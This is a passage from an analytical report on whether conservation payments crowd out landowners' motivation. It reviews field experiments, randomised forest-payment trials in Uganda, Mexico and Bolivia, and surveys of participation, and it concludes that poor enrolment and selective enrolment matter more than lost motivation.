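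An even larger experiment, reviewed by Moros and colleagues, involved 1,200 forest users in Bolivia, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and Uganda. Groups of eight shared an imaginary forest, and each player could cut up to ten trees per round. Players averaged about 3.5 in the first eight rounds. For the next eight, a third of the groups could earn a bonus, which was more likely the fewer trees the group cut. Another third could talk before each round, and the rest had both the bonus and the chance to talk. All groups then played eight more rounds under the original conditions.

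| What groups had in the middle rounds | Change in cutting during those rounds | Change in cutting afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | −19% | −4% |
| Talking | −25% | −19% |
| Bonus and talking | −48% | −23% |

Both columns compare cutting with its level in the first eight rounds. The lasting effect of the bonus alone is small, and it was not statistically significant when the researchers compared whole groups instead of individual decisions. No group played throughout without a bonus or a chance to talk, so the experiment did not directly measure how far cooperation would have drifted down by itself. That drift makes it harder to attribute the result to hidden harm from the bonus. Talking had a much larger lasting effect than money, as one might expect from the earlier Colombian game.

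The researchers suggest that forest users had little intrinsic motivation to lose, because fewer than 5 per cent of them visited forests purely for enjoyment. This explanation counts only enjoyment as intrinsic motivation. If the term also includes conscience and concern for neighbours, the players had plenty to lose, since they were cutting only about a third of what the rules allowed before anyone offered them a bonus or let them talk.

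### Auctions and exclusion

Other experiments did find that incentives left people less willing to help. In *Do conservation auctions crowd out voluntary environmentally friendly activity?*, Kits, Adamowicz and Boxall (2014) studied conservation auctions, in which landowners offer to do conservation work at a price they name and the government accepts the best-value bids. The 160 participants, nearly all university students, each managed an imaginary farm for 12 rounds. In every round they received $2 and could spend some of it on environmentally friendly practices. For each quarter of the available practices a participant adopted, the researchers gave 50 cents to a real environmental charity.

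In half the sessions, players could bid for payments in rounds five to eight. After the auction ended, they adopted about 18 per cent fewer practices than expected from the sessions with no auction. The drop was almost the same whether or not players could see each other's choices and exchange messages, so it did not depend on social pressure within the session. It also remained when Kits and colleagues accounted for how much each player had already given, which is evidence against the idea that players felt they had done their share.

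The evidence is moderately strong. If auctions had no effect, gaps at least this large would turn up about 7 per cent of the time in sessions without messages and 4 per cent in sessions with them. Bidding was optional, and the comparison includes players who never bid or whose bids failed. A government's auction would affect such people too, so the comparison is useful to a government considering one, but it leaves the cause uncertain. Some players may have begun to think of conservation as a business, while others may have resented asking for money and being turned down.

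Resentment probably also explains some findings about exclusion. *No crowding out among those terminated from an ongoing PES program*, by Blanco, Moros and colleagues, describes experiments by Alpízar and colleagues in which some people did not qualify for a payment. People excluded because they had already behaved well donated less, but donations did not fall when the exclusion was random or followed a technical rule. A government that wants additionality has good reason to exclude people who would conserve anyway, yet excluding people on those grounds is what reduced donations in these experiments.

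Payments can also reduce conservation among people who were never eligible for them. Blanco and colleagues cite a game in which Colombian farmers learned that only a neighbouring area would receive payments. Those who thought this unfair conserved less after the payments ended, especially if they disliked inequality.

Blanco and colleagues then looked for the same reaction to a real programme in the Colombian department of Cundinamarca. After its first phase, the programme dropped about half of its 277 participants because their land lay outside new ecological corridors. The researchers interviewed 56 of the dropped farmers and 80 nearby landowners who had never joined. They gave each person 20,000 pesos (about US$5) and invited them to donate some of it to forest charities.

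Farmers who lost their contracts gave an average of 909 pesos more than those who never joined, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1,387 pesos less to 3,205 more, so a large drop in generosity is unlikely but a small one is possible. The farmers who lost contracts did not consider their exclusion unfair, which fits what Alpízar and colleagues found for technical rules.

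The farmers had originally chosen to join the programme, so this was not a randomised experiment. If they had been more generous than their neighbours at the start, the programme could have reduced their generosity to the local average, and the study would have found no difference. Blanco and colleagues did ask about past donations, which were similar in all groups, but nobody had measured motivation before the programme began.

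### Why the results conflict

The kind of incentive seems to explain part of the disagreement, since penalties and restrictive rules have a worse record than payments. Besides the Haifa fine and the weak rule in Colombia, Moros and colleagues list a game with 210 farmers in South Africa and Namibia, in which a restrictive penalty reduced cooperation where farmers trusted each other and had little say over their own decisions.

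How officials present a penalty may matter as much as whether they impose one. When a French city began fining parents who collected their children late from municipal day-care centres, late collections did not increase as they had in Haifa. Officials had involved parents in planning the fine and justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff. The charge rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. Parents would have found it harder to see this fine as a cheap way to buy extra time.

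Payments to individuals have sometimes done better than payments to groups. Moros and colleagues cite two games with farmers in the Andes in which collective payments weakened cooperation or the social norms behind it, while individual payments strengthened them. In their own game, neither kind of payment did clear lasting harm, although conservation in the 2019 sessions was lowest after the collective payment that ended for everyone.

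Researchers also disagree about when to measure the effect. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* (Promberger and Marteau, 2013) explains that psychologists usually remove a reward and then see whether people continue the task. Economists usually look at behaviour while the incentive is in place, and count it as crowding out if a reward makes people do less or a penalty makes them do more.

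This difference appears in the conservation games that Moros and colleagues review. In five games, researchers kept measuring behavior after they removed the incentive, and they found no crowding out. In another five, they measured only while the incentive was in place, and they found some form of crowding out in four. One possible reason is that an incentive sends a discouraging signal whose effect ends when the incentive is removed. But timing cannot fully explain the results, because parents in Haifa kept arriving late and students in the auction sessions remained less generous after the incentives ended. The four games in which researchers found harm also used different incentives, including a penalty and a premium price.

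The setting also matters, above all how motivated people were to begin with. Psychologists have run well over a hundred experiments on rewards for simple tasks such as solving puzzles and drawing pictures. Promberger and Marteau conclude that tangible rewards can undermine motivation for tasks people already do eagerly, but do no harm, and may help slightly, for tasks they find dull. In economic studies, the loss of motivation tends to appear where the parties have conflicting interests. Promberger and Marteau were mainly interested in health programmes, such as payments for giving up smoking, where people typically aren't eager to begin with and the parties' interests don't typically conflict. They found no evidence of crowding out in these programmes.

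Conservation may be similar. According to Monash University's *Do financial rewards improve conservation behaviours or undermine them?*, a summary of the 2025 meta-analysis, payments had the largest effect on people who conserved least at first. These people have less motivation to lose, but they also have more room to improve. A player who already keeps all her land under forest cannot conserve more in response to a payment, but she can conserve less when it ends.

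People in different communities may also interpret the same payment differently. Moros and colleagues describe a game with 157 Colombians who might one day join a PES programme. A payment increased later conservation in indigenous communities when the researchers presented it in terms of people's relationship with the forest, and in *campesino* (peasant farming) communities when they emphasised the forest's practical uses.

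The auction experiment by Kits and colleagues used students instead of farmers, donations to a charity instead of benefits to other players, and competitive bids instead of a fixed payment. Any of these differences could explain why it found harm when most of the farmer experiments did not. The meta-analysis gives some reason to doubt that the charity was responsible, since crowding effects did not differ systematically according to who benefited. Students with no livelihood at stake may have been acting mainly on goodwill, and having to name a price may have encouraged them to think commercially. Kits and colleagues recommend testing their result with landowners before relying on it.

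Overall, the experiments give little reason to expect that an ordinary, temporary payment will make farmers conserve less than they did before. They raise more concern about weakly enforced penalties and about rules that deny payment to people because they have behaved well.

### Three hours in a village hall

The 2019 sessions in Colombia took about three hours, including instructions and a practice round, so players went from receiving a payment to losing it in a single sitting. That may be long enough for them to feel distrusted or start thinking about forest in terms of money, but it is far too short for the slowest of the four channels that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe, in which incentives gradually change the values people acquire.

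A short session could exaggerate harm as well as miss it. Players who have just lost a payment may be annoyed for a few rounds and then forget about it, or they may keep conserving for a while out of habit or gratitude. Most of the evidence on crowding effects comes from games like these. Vorlaufer and colleagues, whose Ugandan study has a six-year follow-up, regard the way researchers have measured these effects as a major limitation of the evidence.

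The stakes in these experiments are also lower than on a farm. In the five-country experiment, cooperative players could take home one or two days' wages. A landholder who loses a conservation payment may have to cut down trees to replace the income, however much she cares about them.

We learn even less about non-participation from the games. Payments in the Colombian sessions applied to everyone in the group once they began. A player could plant crops and earn nothing extra, but she could not refuse the contract, miss the deadline or fail to hear about the offer. Players had no form to fill in and no reason to doubt that the money would arrive. The researchers had also recruited them by telephone from members of a local conservation programme and others who might benefit from it, so farmers who distrust such programmes were probably less likely to come.

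Where people can say no, lost motivation may appear as a refusal to join, as when the Swiss residents turned against the waste site after hearing about compensation. Researchers in the Brazilian state of São Paulo found another example when they offered 350 landowners a place in a hypothetical PES programme at randomly chosen payments. Owners who received the higher offers were less likely to accept than those who received the lowest. The high offers especially put off owners who cared about the environment, while owners who thought the government should pay for protecting water became more willing to join.

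The Brazilian programme was hypothetical, so owners may have answered differently than they would if offered a real contract. They may also have suspected that a generous offer came with hidden obligations. But if the result holds for real contracts, a government that raises its payment to attract more landowners could lose some of those who care most about their trees.

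## Randomised trials of forest payments in Uganda, Mexico and Bolivia

Trials in Uganda, Mexico and Bolivia offered landholders real forest contracts, unlike the village-hall games, and used lotteries to decide who received which offer. The Ugandan trial provides the most evidence on both lost motivation and non-participation, because researchers recorded who enrolled, asked the others why they had not, and interviewed owners again six years after the payments stopped.

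### Who joined the Ugandan programme

In *Cash for Carbon*, Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues (2016) followed forest owners in 121 villages in western Uganda, where people were rapidly clearing trees to grow crops and to sell timber and charcoal. Public lotteries picked 60 of the villages. From 2011 to 2013, a Ugandan conservation charity offered owners in those villages 70,000 shillings (US$28) a year for each hectare of forest they preserved. The average owner had two hectares and could earn about 5 per cent of the average household's income.

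Owners who enrolled had to include all their primary forest. They could still gather firewood and cut small trees for their own use, but not fell medium-sized trees. The charity's staff visited every month or two to look for fresh stumps. Owners who broke the rules could lose their payment but faced no other penalty.

The researchers measured tree cover with satellite images sharp enough to show the crown of a single mature tree. Tree cover fell by 4.2 per cent in the villages where owners were offered payments and by 9.1 per cent in the others, according to the published results that Vorlaufer and colleagues cite. Owners do not seem to have moved their felling elsewhere, since Jayachandran and colleagues found no sign of extra clearing on other land in the same villages or in nearby government reserves.

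The offer roughly halved the loss of trees even though only 180 of the 564 eligible owners in the sample (32 per cent) enrolled. The low enrolment surprised the researchers, because owners could sign up and later change their minds without losing anything.

In a survey towards the end of the programme, two-thirds of the owners who had not enrolled did not know the programme existed or what it involved. Others had missed the day when staff came to their village to collect signed contracts. These two reasons accounted for 77 per cent of non-enrolment, so about half of all eligible owners stayed out because of poor publicity or an awkward sign-up process.

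Another 11 per cent of non-enrolment came from owners who found the contract hard to understand or feared it was a trick to take their land. The true figure may be higher, because people who distrusted outsiders were less likely to answer the survey. The last 12 per cent came from owners who preferred to clear their forest, had land that did not qualify, or had other reasons. Any owners who refused because being paid to conserve offended them would be in this small group.

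Owners who had recently cut down trees to pay for emergencies or other large expenses were also less likely to join. A yearly payment is little help with a sudden expense such as a hospital bill.

### Why the effect was so large

Jayachandran and colleagues checked whether the programme had mainly attracted owners who would have kept their trees anyway. They used data from the comparison villages to predict how much forest each owner would have cleared without the programme. Owners with low predicted clearing were no more likely to enrol than other owners.

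The effect looks too large for the number of owners who joined. The offer saved 0.27 hectares of tree cover per eligible owner. If it had no effect on owners who stayed out, that works out at about 0.85 hectares for each of the 32 per cent who joined. The average owner in the comparison villages lost only 0.35 hectares, so the average participant would have had to be planning to clear far more than that.

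Participants tended to own more land, which may explain part of the gap. Some owners outside the programme may also have cut fewer trees than they otherwise would have. Of the 384 owners who had not enrolled, 46 told the survey team that they had enrolled, and they may have kept their trees in the hope of being paid. Others may have cut fewer trees because their neighbours were cutting fewer.

The estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.48 hectares saved per eligible owner. At the lower end, there is no puzzle to explain. We can be fairly confident that the programme reduced clearing, but less confident about how much of the reduction came from participants.

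### Six years after the last payment

The value of a two-year programme depends heavily on what owners do after it ends. Jayachandran and colleagues estimated that if owners immediately cleared all the trees they had spared, the climate benefit would be 0.7 times the programme's cost. If they went back to clearing at their usual pace, the benefit would be about 12 times the cost, because there would permanently be more forest than without the programme.

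A later satellite study, which Vorlaufer and colleagues cite, found that owners did not clear forest faster after the payments ended to catch up on clearing they had postponed. This is good evidence against serious crowding out, because clearing should have sped up if the payments had left owners less willing to conserve than their neighbours in the comparison villages.

Vorlaufer and colleagues then looked for a change in the owners' motives. In late 2019 they interviewed 753 forest owners, 363 in villages that had received the offer and 390 in villages that had not. Each owner chose one of six packages of 20 tree seedlings, with different mixes of native trees and eucalyptus. One randomly drawn owner in each village received the package they had chosen.

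Eucalyptus grows faster and earns money sooner than native trees, but it uses more water and depletes the soil. An owner who chose native trees was therefore giving up some income for the environment. Almost every owner could name an advantage of native trees, and those who expressed stronger motivation to plant them also chose more of them. This suggests that the choice at least partly reflected their motives.

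| Result in 2019 | Villages with the offer | Comparison villages |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of native trees in the chosen package | 0.606 | 0.575 |
| Owners who chose only native trees | 40.5% | 36.0% |
| Motivation to plant native trees (0 to 1) | 0.787 | 0.783 |
| Belief in one's own ability to protect nature (0 to 1) | 0.688 | 0.705 |
| Perceived benefits of forest (0 to 1) | 0.541 | 0.546 |
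| Owners who said they had planted trees in the past year | 30.8% | 39.9% |
| Owners who said they had planted native trees in the past year | 12.2% | 12.8% |

Vorlaufer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between villages with and without the offer in seedling choice, the three scores or the planting of native trees. The least reassuring result is that tree planting overall was nine percentage points lower in villages with the offer. Nearly all of that gap comes from owners who planted only non-native trees, who made up about 19 per cent of the sample in those villages and 27 per cent in the others.

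This may not be crowding out, in which owners will no longer plant trees unless someone pays them. The programme had paid owners to plant native trees, so any such reluctance should have shown up most clearly in native planting, which was almost the same in both groups. The planting figures also depend on what owners remembered and chose to report, whereas the seedling figures do not.

Nobody measured the owners' motivation before the programme began. The lottery still makes the comparison between villages fair, but it cannot show whether the owners had much motivation to lose. Vorlaufer and colleagues think they did, because owners in the comparison villages, who had never been offered payments, scored 0.783 out of 1 for motivation.

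The study could still have missed a modest effect. It had a good chance of detecting a difference of 9 percentage points in the share of native trees, or about two seedlings in a package of 20. However, only about 35 per cent of the owners interviewed in the villages with the offer had received payments. If the payments affected only those owners, they would have had to choose an average of about five fewer native seedlings each for the study to be likely to detect the effect.

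Opposite effects on participants and non-participants could also have offset each other, but Vorlaufer and colleagues compared the two groups and found no systematic difference. Selection bias is less serious here than usual because most non-participants did not enrol for lack of information, and owners' circumstances before the programme were weak predictors of who enrolled.

Two years of payments may be too short to change people's values, and six years is also long enough for a temporary loss of motivation to fade. Vorlaufer and colleagues therefore suggest treating their result as a lower bound on crowding out. A programme that paid owners for 20 years and then stopped might reduce their motivation more.

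### Letting owners choose which forest to enrol

Owners in the Ugandan programme could not exclude the parts of their primary forest that they wanted to clear. Many larger programmes, including Mexico's national one, allow such exclusions. Izquierdo-Tort and colleagues suspected that Uganda's stricter rule helped to explain the programme's success, and tested the rule in Mexico.

They begin with a model in which a landowner decides what to do with each parcel of forest. Clearing a parcel brings a benefit, *b*, such as income from cattle, and costs *d*. Without a conservation programme, she clears every parcel on which *b* is greater than *d*. Now suppose that a programme pays *p* for each parcel she enrols and lets her choose which ones. She enrols a parcel when

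*p* > *b* − *d*

This resembles the joining condition in Jack and Jayachandran's model, but she applies it to one parcel at a time. The payments change her decision only on parcels where clearing would bring a positive net gain smaller than *p*. She is also paid for every parcel she never wanted to clear.

The woman from the start of the report owns 20 hectares and wants to clear 4 of them. Suppose the programme pays $50 a hectare, and clearing the 4 hectares would bring her net gains of $100, $150, $200 and $250. Each gain is more than the payment, so she enrols only the other 16 hectares. She collects $800 for those and gains another $700 by clearing the 4. The government has paid $800 without preventing any clearing.

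Under a full-enrolment contract, she has to protect all 20 hectares to be paid. She can earn $1,000 by doing so, or $700 by clearing the 4 hectares and giving up the payment. She chooses the $1,000, and the government saves 4 hectares for only $200 more than it would have spent on saving none.

The stricter contract doesn't always protect more forest. If clearing the 4 hectares would earn her $1,200, but only $30 of that would come from one of them, she would reject the full-enrolment contract, or sign it and break it, and clear all 4. Under the ordinary contract she would have enrolled the $30 hectare, the only one the payments could have saved. Which contract protects more forest overall depends on how many owners are in each position.

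### What full enrolment achieved in Mexico

Izquierdo-Tort and colleagues ran their trial in five farming communities in the Lacandon rainforest of southern Mexico. They recruited 64 landholders who had applied to the national programme in 2021 and been turned down because it had run out of money. Their applications already listed the forest they wanted to enrol and left out, on average, 49 per cent of the forest they owned.

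A random draw gave 33 landholders a standard one-year contract for the forest in their application. The other 31 were offered a contract that covered all their forest. Both contracts paid 1,000 pesos (about US$50) a hectare, and landholders who cleared enrolled land received nothing.

| Forest cleared during the trial | Standard contract | Full-enrolment contract |
|---|---|---|
| Forest that owners had applied to enrol | 1.9% | 1.5% |
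| Forest that owners had left out | 28.8% | 15.3% |
| All forest | 14.2% | 8.5% |

The first column measures selective enrolment directly. Landholders with the standard contract cleared very little of the forest they chose to enrol and more than a quarter of the forest they left out. More than nine-tenths of their clearing was on land outside the contract, so nearly all of them could clear forest and still be paid.

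Landholders with the full-enrolment contract cleared 41 per cent less forest overall, and almost all the improvement was on land that they would otherwise have left out. They achieved this even though fewer of them complied. Under the standard contract 91 per cent earned their payment, compared with 71 per cent under the stricter one. (These figures count one landholder in each group who declined the contract.)

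Izquierdo-Tort and colleagues estimate that each peso spent on the full-enrolment contract saved 4.8 times as much forest as a peso spent on the standard contract. This figure is less certain than the difference in clearing, because the trial offered payment to every landholder and the researchers had to use an earlier study to estimate how much forest the standard contract saved.

The trial was small, and the lottery did not produce evenly matched groups. In the year before the trial, landholders who would later receive the full-enrolment offer cleared an average of 18.6 per cent of the forest left out of their applications, while the other group cleared 27.9 per cent, a gap of 9.3 percentage points. During the trial, the gap was 12.6 points with each landholder weighted equally.

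Full enrolment probably reduced clearing, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain. Much of the apparent effect could be a difference between the groups that existed before the trial. However, Izquierdo-Tort and colleagues report that their main results hold up when they adjust for earlier clearing. They also found that, between 2017 and 2023, the full-enrolment group cleared significantly less forest than the other group only in the years of the trial.

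The result also depends on a few large landholders. The 41 per cent figure weights every patch of forest equally, so landholders with more forest count for more. When each landholder counts equally, the difference in clearing across all their forest is 3.9 percentage points and not statistically significant. The stricter contract worked well for landholders with more forest than the median and had no apparent benefit for the rest.

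The researchers had tried to recruit 96 landholders. They could not reach 13, and another 19 declined, some because they had other plans for their land and some because they did not want anyone to measure it. These refusals came before the lottery, so they do not bias the comparison between contracts. However, the result is harder to generalise, because people with other plans for their land are often the ones a programme most needs to attract.

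Everyone in the trial had applied for conservation payments before, and many had taken part in the national programme, so the results are weak evidence about landholders who never apply. The trial had no unpaid group for comparison, so it could not show whether payments weakened motivation. A five-year contract covering all of an owner's forest might also attract fewer people than a one-year contract did.

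### Low coverage in Bolivia

The Bolivian programme, Watershared, gives farmers goods such as barbed wire, fruit trees and beekeeping equipment. In return, they agree not to clear forest and, under the strictest agreements, to keep cattle out of forest beside streams, where the animals contaminate drinking water. Fundación Natura Bolivia, the charity that runs the programme, offered it first to 65 of 129 Andean communities, chosen by lottery, and to the rest about five years later.

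In *An experimental evaluation of the impact of a Payment for Environmental Services*, Wiik, d'Annunzio and colleagues (2019) found no difference in deforestation between the two groups of communities over five years. They saw signs of a small benefit in communities where many people joined, but advise caution because the lottery did not determine how many people joined in each community.

Water quality did not improve either. Pynegar, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *The effectiveness of Payments for Ecosystem Services*, tested water for *E. coli*, a bacterium that indicates faecal contamination, and found no significant difference between communities with and without the offer. Water was dirtier where there was cattle dung in or beside it, so keeping cattle away should help.

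Farmers joined in reasonable numbers. In the communities with the offer, 38 per cent of households in the first survey signed an agreement (Grillos, Bottazzi and colleagues, 2019, *In-kind conservation payments crowd in environmental values*). Among households that researchers were able to interview both before and after the programme, the figure was 47 per cent (Wiik, Jones and colleagues, 2020, *Exploring mechanisms and impacts of an incentive-based conservation program*). Much as in Uganda, some households missed out because they could not attend the meetings where staff explained the programme.

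However, the strictest agreements covered only 2.5 per cent of the eligible land in the typical community, and no more than 18 per cent in any community. Households could choose weaker agreements and decide which parcels to include. The strictest agreement paid the equivalent of $10 a hectare each year, plus $100 for signing. Pynegar and colleagues think higher payments would have brought in more land.

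The land that farmers enrolled was often in the wrong place to protect drinking water, as much of it lay in a different catchment from the community's supply. In communities that received the offer, the researchers visited 68 water intakes and found only 16 on enrolled land whose owner had kept to the agreement. Many communities had already fenced their intakes for their own reasons, and about 60 per cent of intakes were protected from cattle both in communities with the offer and in those without it.

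Pynegar and colleagues concede that they could have reached the same conclusion without a randomised trial, because a map of the enrolled land would have shown that the programme was unlikely to improve water quality.

### How much of the enrolled land was at risk

For *Payment for Environmental "Self-Service"* (2018), Bottazzi, Wiik and colleagues interviewed 507 participating households about 912 parcels of enrolled land to find out what the Bolivian agreements had changed. They asked whether each parcel was suitable for crops or cattle, whether the household had kept to the agreement, and what it would have done with the land otherwise. Only the strictest agreements, which covered 428 of the parcels, required farmers to exclude cattle.

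| What farmers reported | Agreements not to grow crops | Agreements to exclude cattle |
|---|---|---|
| Land was unsuitable for this use anyway | 32% | 28% |
| Land was suitable, but the farmer would not have used it this way | 39% | 25% |
| Farmer broke the agreement | 16% | 8% |
| Farmer changed what they did because of the agreement | 14% | 39% |

The first two rows both represent selective enrolment. Together they account for 71 per cent of the agreements not to grow crops and 53 per cent of the agreements to exclude cattle. Non-compliance was much less common, though it looks more serious by area. Farmers broke agreements covering 28 per cent of the land on which they had promised not to grow crops, but selective enrolment accounted for twice as much of that land.

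Farmers may not have been honest about broken promises, or may have guessed wrongly about what they would have done without the programme. The violations they admitted were about as common as those Natura's staff found during inspections, which is some evidence that they were honest. The last row of the table probably overstates the programme's effect, since farmers may have moved their crops or cattle to land outside the programme.

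Bottazzi and colleagues' figures suggest that 14 per cent of crop agreements made a difference, and that perfect enforcement would have raised this to 30 per cent at best. For cattle agreements, it would have added only 8 percentage points.

### Signs of stronger values in Bolivia

Grillos and colleagues used the same lottery to look for changes in people's values. Unlike Vorlaufer and colleagues in Uganda, they had a survey from before the programme. In it, people chose the two most important values to teach children from a list that included protecting the environment, sharing with others, obedience and success. Researchers repeated the question about five years later.

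People in communities with the offer became more likely to choose protecting the environment, compared with those in the other communities. Grillos and colleagues interpret this as crowding in. They had expected paying in goods and presenting the agreements as an exchange of favours between neighbours to do less harm than paying cash.

Something other than the payments could have caused the change. Natura's staff visited the communities many times to make the offer, and their repeated message about protecting water may have influenced people more than the barbed wire did. The result also comes from only the 333 households that answered all the questions about values in both surveys. Some agreements were still running during the second survey, so it cannot show whether the change outlasted the programme.

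Bottazzi and colleagues also asked farmers what they would do when their agreements ended. Where an agreement had changed their behaviour, farmers planned to keep conserving the land in only about 30 per cent of cases. That alone doesn't suggest they had lost motivation. More worryingly, some farmers planned to stop protecting land they would have protected without the programme. This could be crowding out, but Bottazzi and colleagues note that the farmers' circumstances might have changed since they signed up.

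### The relative size of the failures

In Bolivia, low coverage limited the programme more than anything that happened on the enrolled land. The agreements to exclude cattle covered 2.5 per cent of the eligible land in a typical community, and they changed farmers' behaviour on about 31 per cent of the enrolled area. Multiplied together, these figures suggest that the programme removed cattle from less than 1 per cent of the eligible land.

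If every enrolled hectare had been at risk and every farmer had complied, the figure would have risen only to 2.5 per cent. If farmers had enrolled all the eligible land and the same share of it had made a difference, the figure would have reached 31 per cent. The calculation is rough because the land left out may differ from the land enrolled. Some of the shortfall came from households that joined but enrolled little land, so not all of it is strictly non-participation.

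Selective enrolment was the main problem under Mexico's standard contract. The researchers recruited only people who had already applied for payments, so we can't tell whether non-participation would have been a larger problem among landholders in general. Requiring landholders to enrol all their forest reduced selective enrolment but raised the share who failed to earn their payment from 9 to 29 per cent. The stricter contract was still worthwhile, because the landholders who complied protected much more forest.

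A programme can succeed with a low join rate if it attracts people who would otherwise have cleared their trees, as Uganda's did. Its join rate was 32 per cent, compared with 38 per cent in Bolivia, but it worked better, roughly halving the loss of tree cover. The two programmes differed in many ways, including the size of the payment, so we can't attribute the difference in results to the full-enrolment rule alone.

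Crowding out appears to be the smallest of these problems, although only the Ugandan researchers looked for it long after payments had ended. Any loss of motivation there was too small for a survey of 753 owners to detect, while about half of the eligible owners had not joined the programme because of poor publicity or a missed signing day. An official whose payment scheme is disappointing should therefore check who has heard of it and which land participants have enrolled before worrying about lost motivation. This advice applies to modest, temporary payments. None of the three trials tested a fine or a weakly enforced rule, the incentives that did the most harm in the experiments.

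## Surveys of landowners who joined or declined

Few governments choose at random which landowners receive an offer, so most evidence about why people join conservation schemes comes from enrolment records and questionnaires. These sources cover far more programmes than the trials do, including many in rich countries. They are fairly informative about non-participation but much less so about crowding out.

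### Which contracts attract forest owners

Mitani and Lindhjem (2022), in *Meta-analysis of landowner participation in voluntary incentive programs*, reviewed 52 studies of private forest owners in the United States and northern Europe. They had enough data to analyse 45 of them, which gave 300 estimates of the share of owners who join. The estimates averaged 49 per cent.

That figure overstates participation in real programmes because most of the estimates come from asking owners what they would do. Participation averaged 55 per cent for hypothetical programmes, 47 per cent for altered versions of existing ones and 30 per cent for programmes owners could actually join. Hypothetical programmes may have had better terms, but a gap of 31 percentage points remained after Mitani and Lindhjem adjusted for the contract and the type of survey. They suspect that owners exaggerate their willingness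 to do something socially approved.

The meta-analysis also estimates how the terms of a contract affect participation, with other features held constant.

| Feature of the programme | Change in participation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Contract lasts 31–50 years instead of 1–30 | −12 |
| Contract lasts 51–100 years instead of 1–30 | −30 |
| Contract is permanent instead of 1–30 years | −19 |
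| Owner cannot withdraw, compared with free withdrawal | −13 |
| Owner can withdraw only on certain conditions | −10 |
| Programme is for conservation instead of forestry | +25 |
| Owner receives $1,000 more per hectare every year | +35 |
| Owner receives $1,000 more per hectare, once | +7 |

Owners generally prefer short commitments, but permanent contracts put off fewer of them than contracts of 51 to 100 years. Mitani and Lindhjem suggest that a permanent contract spares owners from worrying about what to do with the land after a contract ends. This result is less certain than the general preference for short commitments because only seven of the studies they reviewed included permanent contracts.

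For the same total spending, paying upfront recruits more landowners than paying annually. An extra $1,000 per hectare on a 30-year contract raises participation by about 7 percentage points if the government pays it all at the start, and by about 1 point if it spreads the money over the 30 years. Annual payments look more effective in the last two rows because an annual payment costs far more over the life of a contract. However, a government that has already paid in full has no instalments left to withhold from an owner who starts felling trees, so paying upfront could also lead to more non-compliance.

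Higher payments attracted more owners on average, so the hypothetical Brazilian scheme in which generous offers put people off looks like an exception. A minority may still refuse money on principle, since average participation can rise even if higher payments put some owners off. Mitani and Lindhjem did not test whether owners' values or other characteristics affected who joined.

*Scaling participation in payments for ecosystem services programs* (Sorice, Donlan and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 138 Chilean fishers about their attitudes and about hypothetical schemes that would pay their association to close 15 hectares of its fishing grounds. Each additional $1,400 or so a year raised the odds of approval by 37 per cent. But when the other terms were unattractive, the schemes did not get majority approval even at the highest payment, $8,100. Better terms, such as a shorter contract and a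 larger expected recovery of shellfish, also won support from fishers who disliked the idea or had little trust in the institutions involved.

Stricter monitoring made no difference to approval. But every version of the scheme included video cameras on the coast, and some added boat patrols, so the fishers could not choose a scheme without monitoring.

### Finnish owners who stayed out

In Finland, Primmer, Paloniemi and colleagues (2014) found that forest owners who expected conservation contracts to have ecological benefits were more likely to have signed one, but those who gave moral and social reasons for conserving were less likely to. Their paper, *Forest owner perceptions of institutions and voluntary contracting for biodiversity conservation*, describes this in its subtitle as "Not crowding out but staying out".

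According to the Finnish Environment Institute (SYKE), whose researchers carried out the study, owners' interest in future contracts depended on expected benefits to their community and society, not on economic opportunities for themselves.

There are at least three possible explanations for why the owners with moral reasons had no contracts. They may already have been protecting their forest and seen no need for a contract, in which case the government saved money by not paying them. They may have found the offer of payment distasteful. Or the owners who signed may once have had equally strong moral reasons and lost them after taking the money. A survey that asks about present views and past contracts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

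Batpurev, Sinclair and colleagues (2025), in *Private land conservation through voluntary biodiversity conservation schemes*, see little danger that Finland's METSO programme crowds out motivation. METSO pays owners in southern Finland for the timber income they give up by protecting their forest. It began in 2008 and had spent about €400 million to protect roughly 80,000 hectares by 2023. Their conclusion is based mainly on Primmer and colleagues' study and on another survey, which found that strongly motivated owners already protect nature outside incentive schemes.

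The second survey supports the first of the three explanations. But as Batpurev and colleagues acknowledge, it sampled forest owners at random rather than targeting those with METSO contracts. It therefore provides little evidence about how payment affected recipients.

Batpurev and colleagues also note that owners renew 54 per cent of their temporary forestry subsidy agreements, which they consider a fairly high rate. But owners who renew are paid again, so renewal is poor evidence that they would conserve without payment.

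About 99 per cent of METSO's funding has gone to permanent protection, in which the owner either accepts a permanent restriction on the land or sells it to the state. These arrangements do not expire, so researchers cannot observe what owners do afterwards. Lost motivation would do little harm on the protected land but could do more on the rest of the owner's forest, because the protected parcels are mostly 8 to 14 hectares and the average holding is 30 to 48 hectares.

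Some owners are outside METSO because it turned them away. In many areas, regional offices lack the money to offer contracts to everyone with valuable forest. A researcher who counted these owners as having declined would misjudge their motives.

### Participants' own accounts in Nebraska and Tasmania

A more direct approach is to ask participants whether they would continue without pay. Ramsdell, Sorice and Dwyer (2015), in *Using financial incentives to motivate conservation of an at-risk species*, asked this of farmers in a Nebraska programme that paid them to help protect the nests of the mountain plover, a ground-nesting grassland bird. Most said they would do at least as much without pay. They tended to feel they took part because they wanted to help, and this feeling was stronger among those who found the programme flexible, felt competent at the work and felt connected to the organisation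 running it.

If the farmers described their own motivation accurately, the payments had not destroyed it, but may not have achieved much either. The North American Bird Conservation Initiative (NABCI) notes that payments may not affect whether farmers mark nests, because so many already want to. That would be a problem of additionality, since the payments would go to farmers who would have marked nests anyway.

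If forest owners overstate their willingness to join a scheme, the farmers could also easily have overstated their willingness to carry on unpaid, which would hide crowding out. But participants who hope to keep receiving money have a reason to tell researchers that conservation will stop without it, and many such answers would suggest crowding out where there was none.

Only participants answered these questions, so the survey could not detect crowding out among farmers who had refused to join because they disliked being paid. The nest-marking programme later paused for lack of money, so researchers could return to the same farmers and compare their predictions with what they did.

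In 2017, researchers in Tasmania, Australia, surveyed landowners in conservation programmes. Some programmes paid participants, while others offered only education or a legal agreement to protect the land. Owners in paid programmes felt just as free and competent as the others, and reported no more conservation work. However, among 162 landowners, those in paid programmes had slightly more self-interested values and weaker personal motivation to protect the environment, after the researchers allowed for differences such as property size and education.

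This could be a sign of crowding out or another case of the selection problem. The researchers had expected the members of a successful paid programme to be less motivated, because it would attract owners who would not join without payment.

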